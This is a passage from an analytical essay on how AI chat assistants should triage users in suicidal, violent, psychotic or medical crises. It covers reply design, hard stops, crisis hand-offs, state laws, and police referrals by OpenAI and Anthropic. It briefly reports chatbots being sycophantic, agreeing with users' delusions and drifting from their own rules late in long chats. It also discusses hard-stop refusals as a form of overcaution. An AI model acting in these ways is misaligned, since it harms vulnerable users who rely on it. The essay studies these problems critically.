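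AI companies have made different trade-offs for business customers. Anthropic requires them to accept 30 days of data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that looks for patterns across interactions but shows OpenAI's staff only the category and severity of an alert. The system targets misuse and would need changes before it could help people in distress. An alert that read "violence, severe" would keep the user's words private, but staff couldn't tell whether the user was the attacker or the victim.

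A triage note could also record who is in danger and when, without quoting the conversation. Even that can be risky on a shared device. A woman whose partner checks her account may be safer if the assistant keeps no visible note of what she told it about him.

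## What should the assistant do in the conversation at each level?

At each urgency level, the assistant's reply should make the necessary action easy to take. The replies proposed here follow clinical guidance where it exists, but clinicians developed that guidance for hospitals, clinics and phone calls, and nobody has tested this set of replies in a chat.

| Level | Ask | Say | Withhold | Offer |
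|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency now | Only what changes the next instruction | What to do, in the first sentence | Lists of possible causes | The emergency number, and company while they call |
| Same day | Directly about the danger, and who can be with them tonight | Whom to contact today, and what would make it an emergency | Any promise that it can wait | A crisis line, poison centre or urgent doctor |
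| Within days | What has helped before | Whom to see and by when | A diagnosis | A safety plan, or help preparing for an appointment |
| No deadline | One question at most, if there is a risk signal | The answer to what they asked | Unneeded warnings | Crisis-line details if they raised suicide |

At every level, the assistant should withhold anything that would help someone do harm, such as information about methods or a target's address. It can refuse such a request and keep talking to the person.

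### Emergency now

An emergency reply should open with the action, for example "Please call an ambulance now", and then give the reason in one sentence. Mentioning heartburn alongside a heart attack gives a reluctant person an excuse to wait. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study were also poor at choosing between a chatbot's suggestions.

In a medical emergency, the assistant should get the person to call an ambulance. The call handler can send a crew and coach a bystander through chest compressions, while a bystander reading a chat doesn't have both hands free. Someone with chest pain should not drive themselves to hospital. If the student's drunk flatmate won't wake but is breathing, she should call for help, roll him onto his side and stay with him. After a poisoning, nobody should make the person vomit unless a specialist says so.

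A suicidal person in immediate danger needs to be with someone and away from whatever they planned to use. The man in the first section is waiting for his flatmate to go out, so the assistant could start by asking him to tell his flatmate now or, if he can't, to call a crisis line or the emergency services. It can also ask him to move away from what he planned to use, without asking what it is.

If the user may attack someone, distance matters again, and the assistant's first instruction might be to leave the house or to stay away from the other person's. A victim whose attacker is in the next room may not be able to speak on the phone, so the assistant should ask whether calling is safe and mention emergency texting where it is available.

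### Asking about suicide

If a message suggests suicidal thoughts, the assistant should ask about them in plain words, such as "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" A question like "You're not thinking of doing anything silly, are you?" invites the answer "no". If the user says yes, the assistant should ask about a plan and its timing.

Asking about suicide does not seem to plant the idea, though many people worry that it could. Gould and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, published in 2005, with 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. Half answered a survey that included questions about suicide, and the other half answered the same survey without them. Two days later, 4.7% of the students who had been asked reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among students who had attempted suicide before,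 those who were asked seemed slightly less suicidal afterwards. A 2014 review by Dazzi and colleagues covered 13 studies of adults and adolescents, none of which found a significant increase in suicidal thoughts.

This evidence justifies asking, but it comes from questionnaires and human interviewers. It doesn't show that a chatbot can safely repeat the question every few messages.

### Same day

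At the same-day level, the assistant should name one person or service to contact, say when to do it, and explain what to do if nobody answers. It should also tell the user which changes would make the problem more urgent, which doctors call safety-netting. For example, someone with a bruised chest can see a doctor today, but should call an ambulance if the pain spreads or breathing becomes difficult.

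Someone who is drunk and wishes they were dead needs a sober friend to stay with them overnight. Someone who is furious with a relative could sleep elsewhere. A woman whose former husband is following her needs a domestic violence service, and the assistant shouldn't urge her to confront him.

General advice may be too weak when a user shows signs of mania. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI describes a user who hasn't slept for two nights and enthusiastically claims to be invincible and able to drive around the clock. OpenAI planned for ChatGPT to explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommend rest. That would be better than playing along, but someone with mania may be unable to rest. The assistant should tell this user to avoid driving and to see a doctor that day with someone they trust.

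### When the user may be deluded

Langlands and colleagues published first-aid recommendations for psychosis in 2008, based on consensus among panels of clinicians, carers and people with experience of psychosis, not on a trial. They recommend that the helper treat the person's fear as real, without dismissing the delusion, arguing about it or encouraging it.

If a user is frightened by what they think their neighbours are doing, the assistant could write, "That sounds frightening. I can't tell from here what your neighbours are doing, but I'd like to help you stay safe tonight." It could then ask questions to find out how urgent the situation is. If the user asks whether it believes them, it should answer honestly once and then return to their safety.

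OpenAI's October 2025 account of its safety work includes a blunter sample reply. A terrified user writes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT acknowledges the fear, then says that no aircraft or outside force can do that. The denial is accurate because the claim is physically impossible, and the chatbots in *DelusionEval* did harm by agreeing with users. But a flat denial may drive the person away, and it would be a serious mistake if the user were describing a real stalker.

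The reply is blunt, but the bigger problem is that it gives five calming steps before mentioning a doctor or a friend, and never asks whether the user has slept, is alone or intends to do anything about the aircraft.

A model that has learned to be agreeable may be less likely to change course when it should. In December 2025, Anthropic gave its models older conversations in which a previous Claude might have been sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. Haiku 4.5 corrected course in 37% of them and Opus 4.5 in 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, and found that users sometimes thought it pushed back too much. Newer models have replaced both, but developers still have to balance warmth and disagreement.

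### Within days, or no deadline

For someone with suicidal thoughts but no present intent, the assistant can suggest a safety plan, which Saltz and Leibowicz describe as a document that the person and a helper write together. It lists warning signs, ways of coping, people to turn to, emergency contacts, and steps to make the means of suicide harder to reach.

The evidence for safety plans is fairly good. Stanley and colleagues (2018) compared 1,186 suicidal patients who received a safety plan and follow-up calls at five American veterans' emergency departments with 454 who received usual care at four others. Over six months, 3.0% of the first group and 5.3% of the second attempted suicide or showed other suicidal behaviour. Patients with plans also had about twice the odds of attending a mental health appointment. The hospitals weren't randomly assigned, so other differences between them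 could explain part of the gap. A 2021 meta-analysis by Nuij and colleagues pooled six studies and found 43% less suicidal behaviour with such plans, but no effect on suicidal thoughts.

In the Stanley study, a clinician helped write the plan and staff phoned the patient afterwards. A form filled in alone may help less. It also suits a calm moment better than a crisis, so an assistant shouldn't offer it in place of emergency help.

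People who injure themselves without wanting to die need a different response. Saltz and Leibowicz point to dialectical behavioural therapy, which teaches other ways to get through intense emotion, such as paced breathing or hard exercise, while acknowledging what the injury does for the person. An assistant can suggest these techniques along with an appointment. It can also gently question a hopeless belief, for instance by offering to look at the evidence with a user who feels like a burden.

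If a user may have early psychosis, the assistant could help them write down what has changed and choose someone to take to the appointment. If a user is taking drugs, it could explain, without lecturing, how to reach a local service.

At "no deadline", the assistant should mostly answer the question. The bereaved woman in the first section might want to talk about her brother. After asking how she is now, the assistant could ask about the friends who sat with her after her suicide attempt, because close relationships help protect people from suicide. One line with a crisis number is enough.

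### Should the assistant stop the conversation?

Some assistants have responded to any mention of suicide with a "hard stop": they show a hotline number and refuse to continue. This is quick and predictable, and developers only have to check the wording once. It also protects users from a model whose answers get worse as the conversation goes on. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own rules.

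A Californian bill would have made a version of this compulsory. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), the first credible statement of intent or desire to harm oneself or others would trigger a warning and crisis-line details. After a second within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the case. The bill's rationale is that a pause interrupts rumination and reduces impulsive acts. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *AB 1988* (2026), lists deaths in which families allege that a chatbot encouraged the person, and not replying would have been better than such encouragement.

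The bill has two serious flaws. An earlier draft set the pause at 20 minutes, but the later draft sets no limit on how long the review may take, so a person could wait all night. The bill would also penalise honesty, because if a user hints at suicide and the assistant asks directly, a truthful "yes" could count as the second statement and end the conversation. The bill passed the Assembly, but its author then cancelled the last scheduled Senate committee hearing in June 2026.

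A hard stop can feel like abandonment to someone who has just disclosed something difficult. Repeating a hotline number the user has already rejected adds nothing, and Saltz and Leibowicz note that telling someone to call a hotline isn't a safety plan.

Whether to continue depends on how good the assistant's replies are. Suppose a good reply does an amount of good $B$ compared with stopping, a harmful one does an amount of damage $H$, and a share $q$ of replies are harmful. Continuing is better on average if

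$$(1-q)B > qH, \quad \text{or} \quad q < \frac{B}{B+H}$$

If a harmful reply does nine times as much damage as a good one does good, continuing the conversation is worthwhile only when fewer than 10% of replies are harmful. Anthropic's December 2025 tests found that Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. The other 14% weren't all harmful, because a reply could also fail by being too pushy about resources. A developer would need to count the harmful ones separately. A weak model may do less damage by stopping, but a strong one should keep talking and include a crisis line number in its reply.

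### Crisis lines and hand-offs

The case for a hard stop also depends on what happens after the user sees the crisis line number. In a 2007 study of American crisis lines, Gould and colleagues assessed 1,085 suicidal callers at the start and end of their calls and found that intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain had fallen. Only about a third of the callers took part in the follow-up, and the study had no comparison group. A 2020 review by Hoffberg and colleagues found little high-quality evidence on crisis lines. Crisis lines are reasonable to offer, but researchers haven't shown how many suicides they prevent.

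Many people in crisis never call a crisis line. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) studied users of Koko, a mental health app, whose posts indicated a crisis. Only 22% said they were very likely to use the crisis services the app listed. Common reasons for not using them were that people just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense. In a randomised trial, a short automated exchange about such obstacles increased the reported use of crisis services by 23%, although only 41% of participants answered the follow-up. An assistant could therefore ask what makes calling difficult, and suggest texting to someone who hates the phone.

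In a "warm hand-off", a helper connects the person directly to the next service. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found warm hand-offs significantly more effective than electronic referral for adolescents with depression or anxiety. A chatbot button that starts a call removes one step, but the counsellor who answers still knows nothing about the conversation. The assistant could offer to draft two sentences for the user to read out or paste, so they don't have to start over.

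### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do

All three assistants point suicidal users to crisis services, but they do it differently.

| | What the user sees | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Local crisis contacts, sometimes with calming exercises | The conversation continues |
| Claude | A banner with helplines and a safety-plan tool | The conversation continues, and the banner stays away for about two hours |
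| Gemini | A one-touch card for calling, texting or chatting with a crisis line | The card stays on screen once the user has engaged with it |

ChatGPT's "grounding" exercises direct users' attention to their surroundings, for example by asking them to name five things they can see. These exercises may ease panic, but they don't establish whether the person has a suicide plan. OpenAI says ChatGPT refuses requests for suicide or self-harm instructions and shows local crisis resources.

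For Claude, a separate classifier decides when to show the banner. According to Anthropic's published protocol, it also screens for users worried about someone else and for fiction centred on suicide. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that users can dismiss the banner and that Koko's safety-plan tool takes about five minutes. The banner doesn't reappear for about two hours, so a novelist who triggers it with a chapter could disclose their own suicide plan an hour later and not see it. Claude would then have to include the crisis contacts in its reply.

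Google seems to have changed its approach most. In February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz reported that Gemini redirected high-risk users to crisis results without continuing the conversation. Google's *An update on our mental health work* describes a newer one-touch card and a milder "Help is available" panel for users who may need mental health information. *Google is putting a crisis hotline inside its Gemini AI chatbot* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the conversation can now continue with the card on screen. The card and panel together are a simple form of triage, though neither gives the user a deadline.

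Other AI companies publish less. Saltz and Leibowicz found that Meta left such measures to developers who build on its Llama models, that xAI's Grok reportedly showed crisis resources inconsistently, and that DeepSeek had no public policy on them.

Showing a crisis line number is easier than judging what kind of response a user needs. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude with teenagers in mind, although Anthropic restricts it to adults. Claude gave crisis resources when users signalled an emergency, but it couldn't reliably judge when to inform, when to listen and when to refer. Public guidance rarely distinguishes between levels of urgency. One exception is OpenAI's principles for users under 18, which call for ChatGPT to urge teenagers at imminent risk to contact emergency services or crisis resources.

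### What the law requires

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). The law mainly requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and to refer users who express them to a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025).

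The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in effect since 1 January 2026, bars companies from running a companion chatbot without a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a crisis referral for users who express either, and the company must publish details of the protocol. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

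Neither law distinguishes between a passing wish to be dead and a plan to die by suicide tonight, or requires the chatbot to ask the user a question. From July 2027, Californian companies must also report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. That figure will rise if an assistant identifies more people in danger, but also if it refers more people who aren't, such as novelists writing about suicide.

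It isn't certain that either law covers a general-purpose assistant. The text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) covers systems designed to simulate a human relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and sustaining a personal dialogue. It excludes products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so the maker of a general assistant could argue for exemption.

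California's definition is broader and covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) think it probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. In its analysis, the Assembly committee names ChatGPT and Gemini as possible companion chatbots, but also interprets the 2025 law as covering only platforms that offer several chatbots. A developer of a single assistant might rely on that interpretation, but it would be a poor reason to have no protocol.

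A newer Californian law for children distinguishes urgent cases. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the company must give a clear referral to every child who needs one. If it finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must also either provide a direct connection to a crisis line or notify a linked parent. These duties begin in July 2027. The law applies to anyone who offers "a companion chatbot", so the argument about platforms with several chatbots wouldn't work here.

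*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and several also cover violence to others or eating disorders. Oregon's law takes the opposite approach to the Californian pause bill. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, the chatbot must provide "additional intervention" based on clinical best practice, so showing the same helpline number again wouldn't be enough.

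## When should someone outside the conversation be told?

When an assistant gives a user a crisis-line number, the user still has to contact the line. If the user can't or won't, the company that runs the assistant may be able to tell someone else. The company's possible responses range from a software flag that no person sees to a call to the police.

| Step | Who learns about the user | Current use |
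|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Nobody | Screening for violence, self-harm and other dangers |
| Human review | Trained staff | Flagged conversations |
| Chosen contact | A friend or relative the user named | Adults at risk of self-harm, on ChatGPT |
| Parent | A parent with a linked account | Teenagers in acute distress, on ChatGPT |
| Police | Officers, and perhaps later a court | Threats to other people |
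| Ambulance | A dispatcher and crew | None known |

OpenAI says its reviewers read a flagged exchange with the surrounding conversation and any earlier pattern of behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user, or refer the case for deeper investigation.

No case goes through every step in the table. Reviewers refer threats to other people directly to the police, but when an adult has suicidal thoughts, the most the company does is tell a friend. OpenAI cited privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The table has no specific step for intoxication, psychosis or medical illness. If a user tells the assistant how much they have drunk and then stops replying, the company will probably not tell anyone.

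Sending an ambulance would be difficult because the company often doesn't know where the user is. It may have only a billing address, which could be out of date or a post-office box. In most emergencies, the assistant can get help sooner by persuading the user, or someone with them, to call emergency services.

### What therapists and crisis lines have to do

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. He didn't name Tatiana Tarasoff, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that he meant her. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers questioned him, thought he was rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

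Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they conclude, or by the standards of their profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the case, that can mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. California later narrowed the duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. Some other states also require therapists to act, while others only permit it.

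The police already knew about Poddar, so telling them was not enough. School threat assessment teams also warn the intended victim, but OpenAI's account of its process has no such step. A company often couldn't identify or reach the victim, so the police are the practical choice. The company's report should make clear who is in danger so that officers can warn them.

For suicide, the closest precedent is the policy of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, the American network of crisis centres. The policy defines risk as imminent when a person's present state could soon lead to actions that could kill them. Counsellors must first try to get the caller's cooperation and use the least invasive approach that will keep them safe. If the caller can't or won't cooperate, counsellors send the emergency services without consent.

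Gould and colleagues (2016) studied 491 calls from people whom counsellors had judged to be at imminent risk. The counsellors secured the caller's cooperation in about three quarters of the calls and sent help without it in about a quarter. Fewer than 2% of all calls to the network have involved the emergency services. An assistant could follow the same order and ask the user to accept help before anyone considers sending it without their agreement.

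Neither precedent directly binds a company that runs an assistant. The *Tarasoff* duty arises from the special relationship between therapist and patient, and courts use professional standards to judge whether the therapist met it. Company reviewers have never met the user, and no profession has set standards for reading chats. The 988 policy applies only to centres in the network. American law lets communications providers tell the authorities about an emergency that threatens someone's life, but it doesn't require them to, and it isn't clear whether it covers chatbots. Courts may yet extend the duty. NetNewsLedger's *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (2026) mentions a Californian lawsuit alleging that OpenAI should have alerted the police to warning signs in a user's conversations.

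### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content. Human reviewers banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister later that month. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered a second account that its system for spotting returning banned users had missed, and gave it to the police. O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had begun revising its criteria several months earlier, with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. The new criteria allow for a user who may be about to commit violence but never mentions a target, means and timing. Under these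 criteria, OpenAI would have referred the banned account. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police.

The reviewers may have been right that an attack was not imminent in June, since it came eight months later. The weakness was in the rule, which treated how likely the person was to attack and how soon as a single question. Someone who is seriously considering violence but has set no date does not meet such a threshold, however dangerous they are. Assessors who use the HCR-20 judge likelihood and imminence separately.

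Canada's Supreme Court took a broader view of imminence in *Smith v. Jones* (1999). The court had to decide whether a psychiatrist could disclose an accused man's plan to kill, which the psychiatrist had learned about in confidence. It required a clear, serious and imminent danger, but held that the urgency could relate to the future and that a specific deadline wasn't always necessary.

A better taxonomy would have given the reviewers an option between banning the user and calling the police. With the six fields proposed earlier, they could have recorded violence as the domain, other people as those in danger, and the timing as unknown. Unknown timing is a reason to ask the user a question and then review the case again within days. A ban withdraws the company's help with any planning, but it prevents both of these steps, because it ends the conversation in which the assistant could have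 asked, and the user can open another account that nobody connects to the old one. OpenAI has since announced that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which a user keeps fixating on hurting someone, and this could have the same disadvantage.

None of this shows that a better taxonomy would have prevented the attack. O'Leary's letter doesn't describe the messages, so outsiders can't tell how alarming they were. A report to the police in June would have helped only if officers had found grounds to act and their action had still had an effect in February. The officers who questioned Poddar had a psychologist's warning and still let him go.

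People also judge such decisions more harshly when they know the outcome was bad. In an experiment published in 1996, LaBine and LaBine gave members of the public descriptions of therapists treating potentially dangerous patients. The descriptions were identical except for the outcome. Participants who read that the patient had become violent were more likely to consider the violence foreseeable and the therapist negligent.

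OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today has the same problem, because whoever applied the new criteria already knew about the attack. A fairer test would mix the account with others flagged in the same month, give them all to reviewers who didn't know the case, and count how many met the new criteria. If 500 did, and only this one belonged to a future attacker, the looser rule would have caught this case but also led to 499 other reports to the police.

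### A contact the user chose

OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact in May 2026 for adults who may be at risk of self-harm. A user names one adult, who must accept the invitation within a week. If an automated system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation themselves. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the exchange, and OpenAI says it tries to complete this review in under an hour. If the reviewers agree the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message explaining that self-harm came up and asking them to check in. The message includes no transcript or details of the chat.

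This follows the 988 policy in that the user consents in advance, hears about the alert before it goes out, and has a chance to act first. An hour is fast enough for a same-day case but far too slow for an emergency, and it doesn't include the time the contact takes to read the message and reach the user. The man in the first section was waiting for his flatmate to go out, so he might have attempted suicide before a reviewer opened the case. For someone like him, the assistant needs to act in the conversation without waiting for the review.

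The message also doesn't say how soon the contact should act. OpenAI could add an urgency level without revealing anything the user wrote. If the message said "Please try to reach them tonight", a sister would know not to wait until the weekend to phone.

The bigger weakness is that the feature does nothing for people who haven't set it up, and many may not know it exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), Rhitu Chatterjee asked several ChatGPT users about it, and none had heard of it from the app. A colleague then opened a new account, and ChatGPT didn't mention the feature. When she asked about it by voice, the chatbot suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact didn't yet work with voice and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to a distressed user who is typing. The company also said that adoption was good but gave no figures.

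Suppose that 5% of suicidal users had set up a contact, that the system detected 80% of those in serious danger, and that half the contacts responded in time. The feature would help

$$0.05 \times 0.80 \times 0.50 = 2\%$$

of the people who needed it. Perfect detection would raise that to only 2.5%, while getting half of all users to enrol would raise it to 20%. These numbers are invented, but they show why it could matter more to present the feature when people first sign up than to improve the classifier.

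The experts NPR interviewed had mixed views on it. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University would offer it to everyone before any emergency. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, found the set-up fairly simple but thought it might be harder for someone very upset. People in her organisation's focus groups who had lived with suicidal thoughts had asked for something like it. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, doubted that a chatbot could persuade people to choose a contact if they had never confided in anyone. Many of them believe they are a burden, and a clinician would help them decide whom to choose.

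### Parents

Trusted Contact grew out of alerts for parents. A parent and a teenager link their ChatGPT accounts, and if the system and human reviewers find signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parent by email, text message or app. Like a trusted contact, the parent can't read the conversation.

Teenagers don't choose their parents, so this alert carries a risk that Trusted Contact mostly avoids. If a girl writes that she wants to die because her father hits her, a message to her father could put her in more danger. Alerting a parent who rejects their child's sexuality could also do harm. Before sending an alert, reviewers should check whether the parent is part of the problem, and if so choose a crisis line or a child protection service instead.

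It is less clear what happens if no parent answers. In September 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would contact the authorities if a suicidal teenager was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach the parents. The company's April 2026 account mentions police referrals only for harm to others.

### OpenAI's police referrals

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. OpenAI has over a billion weekly users, so that is roughly one referral for every five million of them. The company says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots.

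Rijo points out that OpenAI didn't say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned a specific person, how many led to arrests, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. Without knowing how many cases the reviewers considered, nobody can tell whether 200 reflects careful selection or a system that misses most of the danger. The figure also excludes cases in which the authorities approached OpenAI, whose *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for users' content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026.

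As evidence that referrals work, OpenAI linked to news reports about two cases. In one, police in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo arrested a 36-year-old farmer who had allegedly used ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before a court released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. If those dates are right, he was detained around 20 June, so this referral can't be one of the 200.

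The man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The objection matters for any referral, whether or not this man is guilty. The replies could show that the user was writing a story, that the chatbot had encouraged him, or that he had ignored repeated attempts to talk him out of it. If a company discloses messages, it should include enough of both sides for an investigator to understand them. It should also mark which facts the user stated and which the reviewers inferred.

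### Anthropic's police reports

Most of what the public knows about Anthropic's reports comes from police records. Reporters at the *San Francisco Standard* found that the company had made at least nine reports to the city's police in 2026 about threats to its staff and offices, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). Five of the reports were about messages to Claude or customer support, and in all five Anthropic gave the police details that identified the user.

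The table shows three of those five cases and two others. The Florida details come from Constantin's *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (2026), Wilkins's *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026), and Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026). The Korean case comes from Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026).

| Case | What the user wrote | What followed |
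|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma, June | Angry about a refund, he would come to the office armed | Staff found a history of violence and thought the threat credible, but he kept his account |
| San Francisco, July | An attack on the headquarters that afternoon | Anthropic reported it the next day, and its analyst did not find it credible |
| San Francisco, August | He had bought a weapon, and the chief executive was his target | Anthropic banned him; he said he had been joking, and police had not arrested him by 4 September |
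| Florida, September | She would attack a sheriff's office and, the next night, had a new weapon | Police arrested her at home, and she faces a second-degree felony charge |
| South Korea, reported in December | A threat against Anthropic's headquarters | Anthropic told the FBI, and Korean police visited but found no dangerous materials |

The timing in the San Francisco case is hard to reconcile with imminent danger. The August user wrote on a Friday afternoon, and Brinsa notes that Anthropic told the police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday. If the staff believed the threat, they should have called at once; otherwise they were reporting for the record, which is closer to what the employee in that case told the police. A company may reasonably want a record of threats against its own people, but the user's name still ends up in a police file. The company should tell the police how urgent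 it believes the case is, so that officers don't treat a formality as an emergency.

In July, Claude replied to the threat with a suicide helpline, although the user had written that they were not in crisis. Offering the number did no obvious harm, but it addressed self-harm when the stated danger was to other people. An assistant that recorded who was in danger would have been more likely to respond to the threat.

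Anthropic also seems to vary in how much evidence it shares with law enforcement. The American Prospect reports that in the August case, the company declined to show police the messages, citing internal policy. In the Korean case, it gave the FBI messages and user data. Withholding the messages protects the user's privacy, but officers must then judge the threat from someone else's summary.

The sheriff said the Florida woman told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. People write things in diaries that they would never do, but threat assessors treat preparation such as acquiring a new weapon as a warning behaviour. Her case is the only one in the table in which the threat was not against Anthropic, so these cases are little evidence of how the company treats threats to a neighbour or a former wife. Brinsa objects that Anthropic's policies describe what it may disclose but not who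 decides, how quickly or by what threshold.

### Should the law require companies to report?

After Tumbler Ridge, Canada's justice minister warned that the government would regulate AI companies if OpenAI didn't make changes, and the premier of British Columbia called for national rules on when AI companies must contact the police. The argument for such rules is that each company now sets its own threshold and decides in private whether it has followed that threshold. As a result, one company may report an embarrassed man who says he was joking, while another may ban a future killer without telling anyone. With a shared rule, companies would at least have to handle similar threats the same way.

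The law professor Michael Geist, in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues against a duty to report. He distinguishes rules about what a chatbot may write from rules that make companies watch what their users write. He argues that the duty would presumably extend to email and text messages, and that a low threshold for reporting would expose innocent people to police investigations "or worse". Geist accepts that reporting the Tumbler Ridge account would have been better in hindsight, but he would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it.

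A badly designed duty could also flood the police with reports. Suppose a company pays a $10 million penalty if it fails to report someone who then attacks, while each report costs it $500 in staff time. It will save money by reporting anyone whose chance of attacking is above 500 in 10 million, or one in 20,000. In the earlier example of violence screening, about one flagged user in 7,000 was a true case, so this company would report every flagged user. A penalty for careless reports, or legal protection for companies that follow a sound procedure, would reduce the incentive to over-report.

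Some evidence suggests that a duty to report can backfire even among therapists. Edwards (2014) compared American states before and after they adopted laws based on *Tarasoff* and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have hidden violent thoughts or avoided treatment, and therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. This is a single study, and other differences between the states could explain part of the result. But chat users could react the same way, and it is easier for them to switch to an unmonitored assistant than for a patient to find another therapist.

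American law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. That duty is a poor model for threats, because the material is illegal whatever the user intended, whereas a reviewer who reads "I could kill him" has to interpret what the user meant.

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026. It would create a Digital Safety Act and a commission (Department of Justice Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026). Karadeglija's *Ottawa moves to bar kids under 16 from social media, regulate chatbots* (2026) focuses on the new regulator and the age limit. For chatbots, the bill includes a duty to act responsibly and crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work*, 2026). A crisis protocol could range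 from giving a helpline number to calling the police, and one advocate in that article says the bill's value depends on how the details are worked out. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026).

The American state laws in the previous section mostly require companies to refer the user to help, not to report the user to anyone. California's law for children comes closest to a reporting duty, but the report goes to a parent and covers only suicide and self-harm.

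Geist would first require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case, along with yearly totals of their disclosures to the authorities. If those standards turned out to be too strict, governments could then write uniform ones. Publication wouldn't protect anyone immediately, but legislators need these figures before they set a threshold.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to particular statistics. The most useful ones would show, for each urgency level, how many cases reviewers saw, how many they referred and to whom, how many hours that took, and what the people contacted found when they arrived.

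## What do missed emergencies and false alarms cost, and where should the threshold be?

A company that publishes how many cases it escalates must still decide how sure to be before it escalates one. That threshold depends on how much harm missed emergencies and false alarms each cause.

### What a miss costs

Under-triage does much of its harm through delay. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, returned to the Kaiser Permanente hospitals in their earlier study. They examined 5,929 patients with bleeding around the brain, a tear in the aorta or a major heart attack, more than a third of whom nurses had under-triaged. Under-triaged patients with a torn aorta spent 64 minutes longer in the department than correctly triaged ones, and doctors ordered a key drug 18 minutes later. For bleeding around the brain,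 the drug order came 33 minutes later. (The paper's opening summary swaps the two drug delays.)

Sax and colleagues cite estimates that a tear near the heart kills 0.5% to 2% of patients every hour. If under-triage delayed surgery by the full 64 minutes, roughly one in every 50 to 200 of these patients would die because of the delay.

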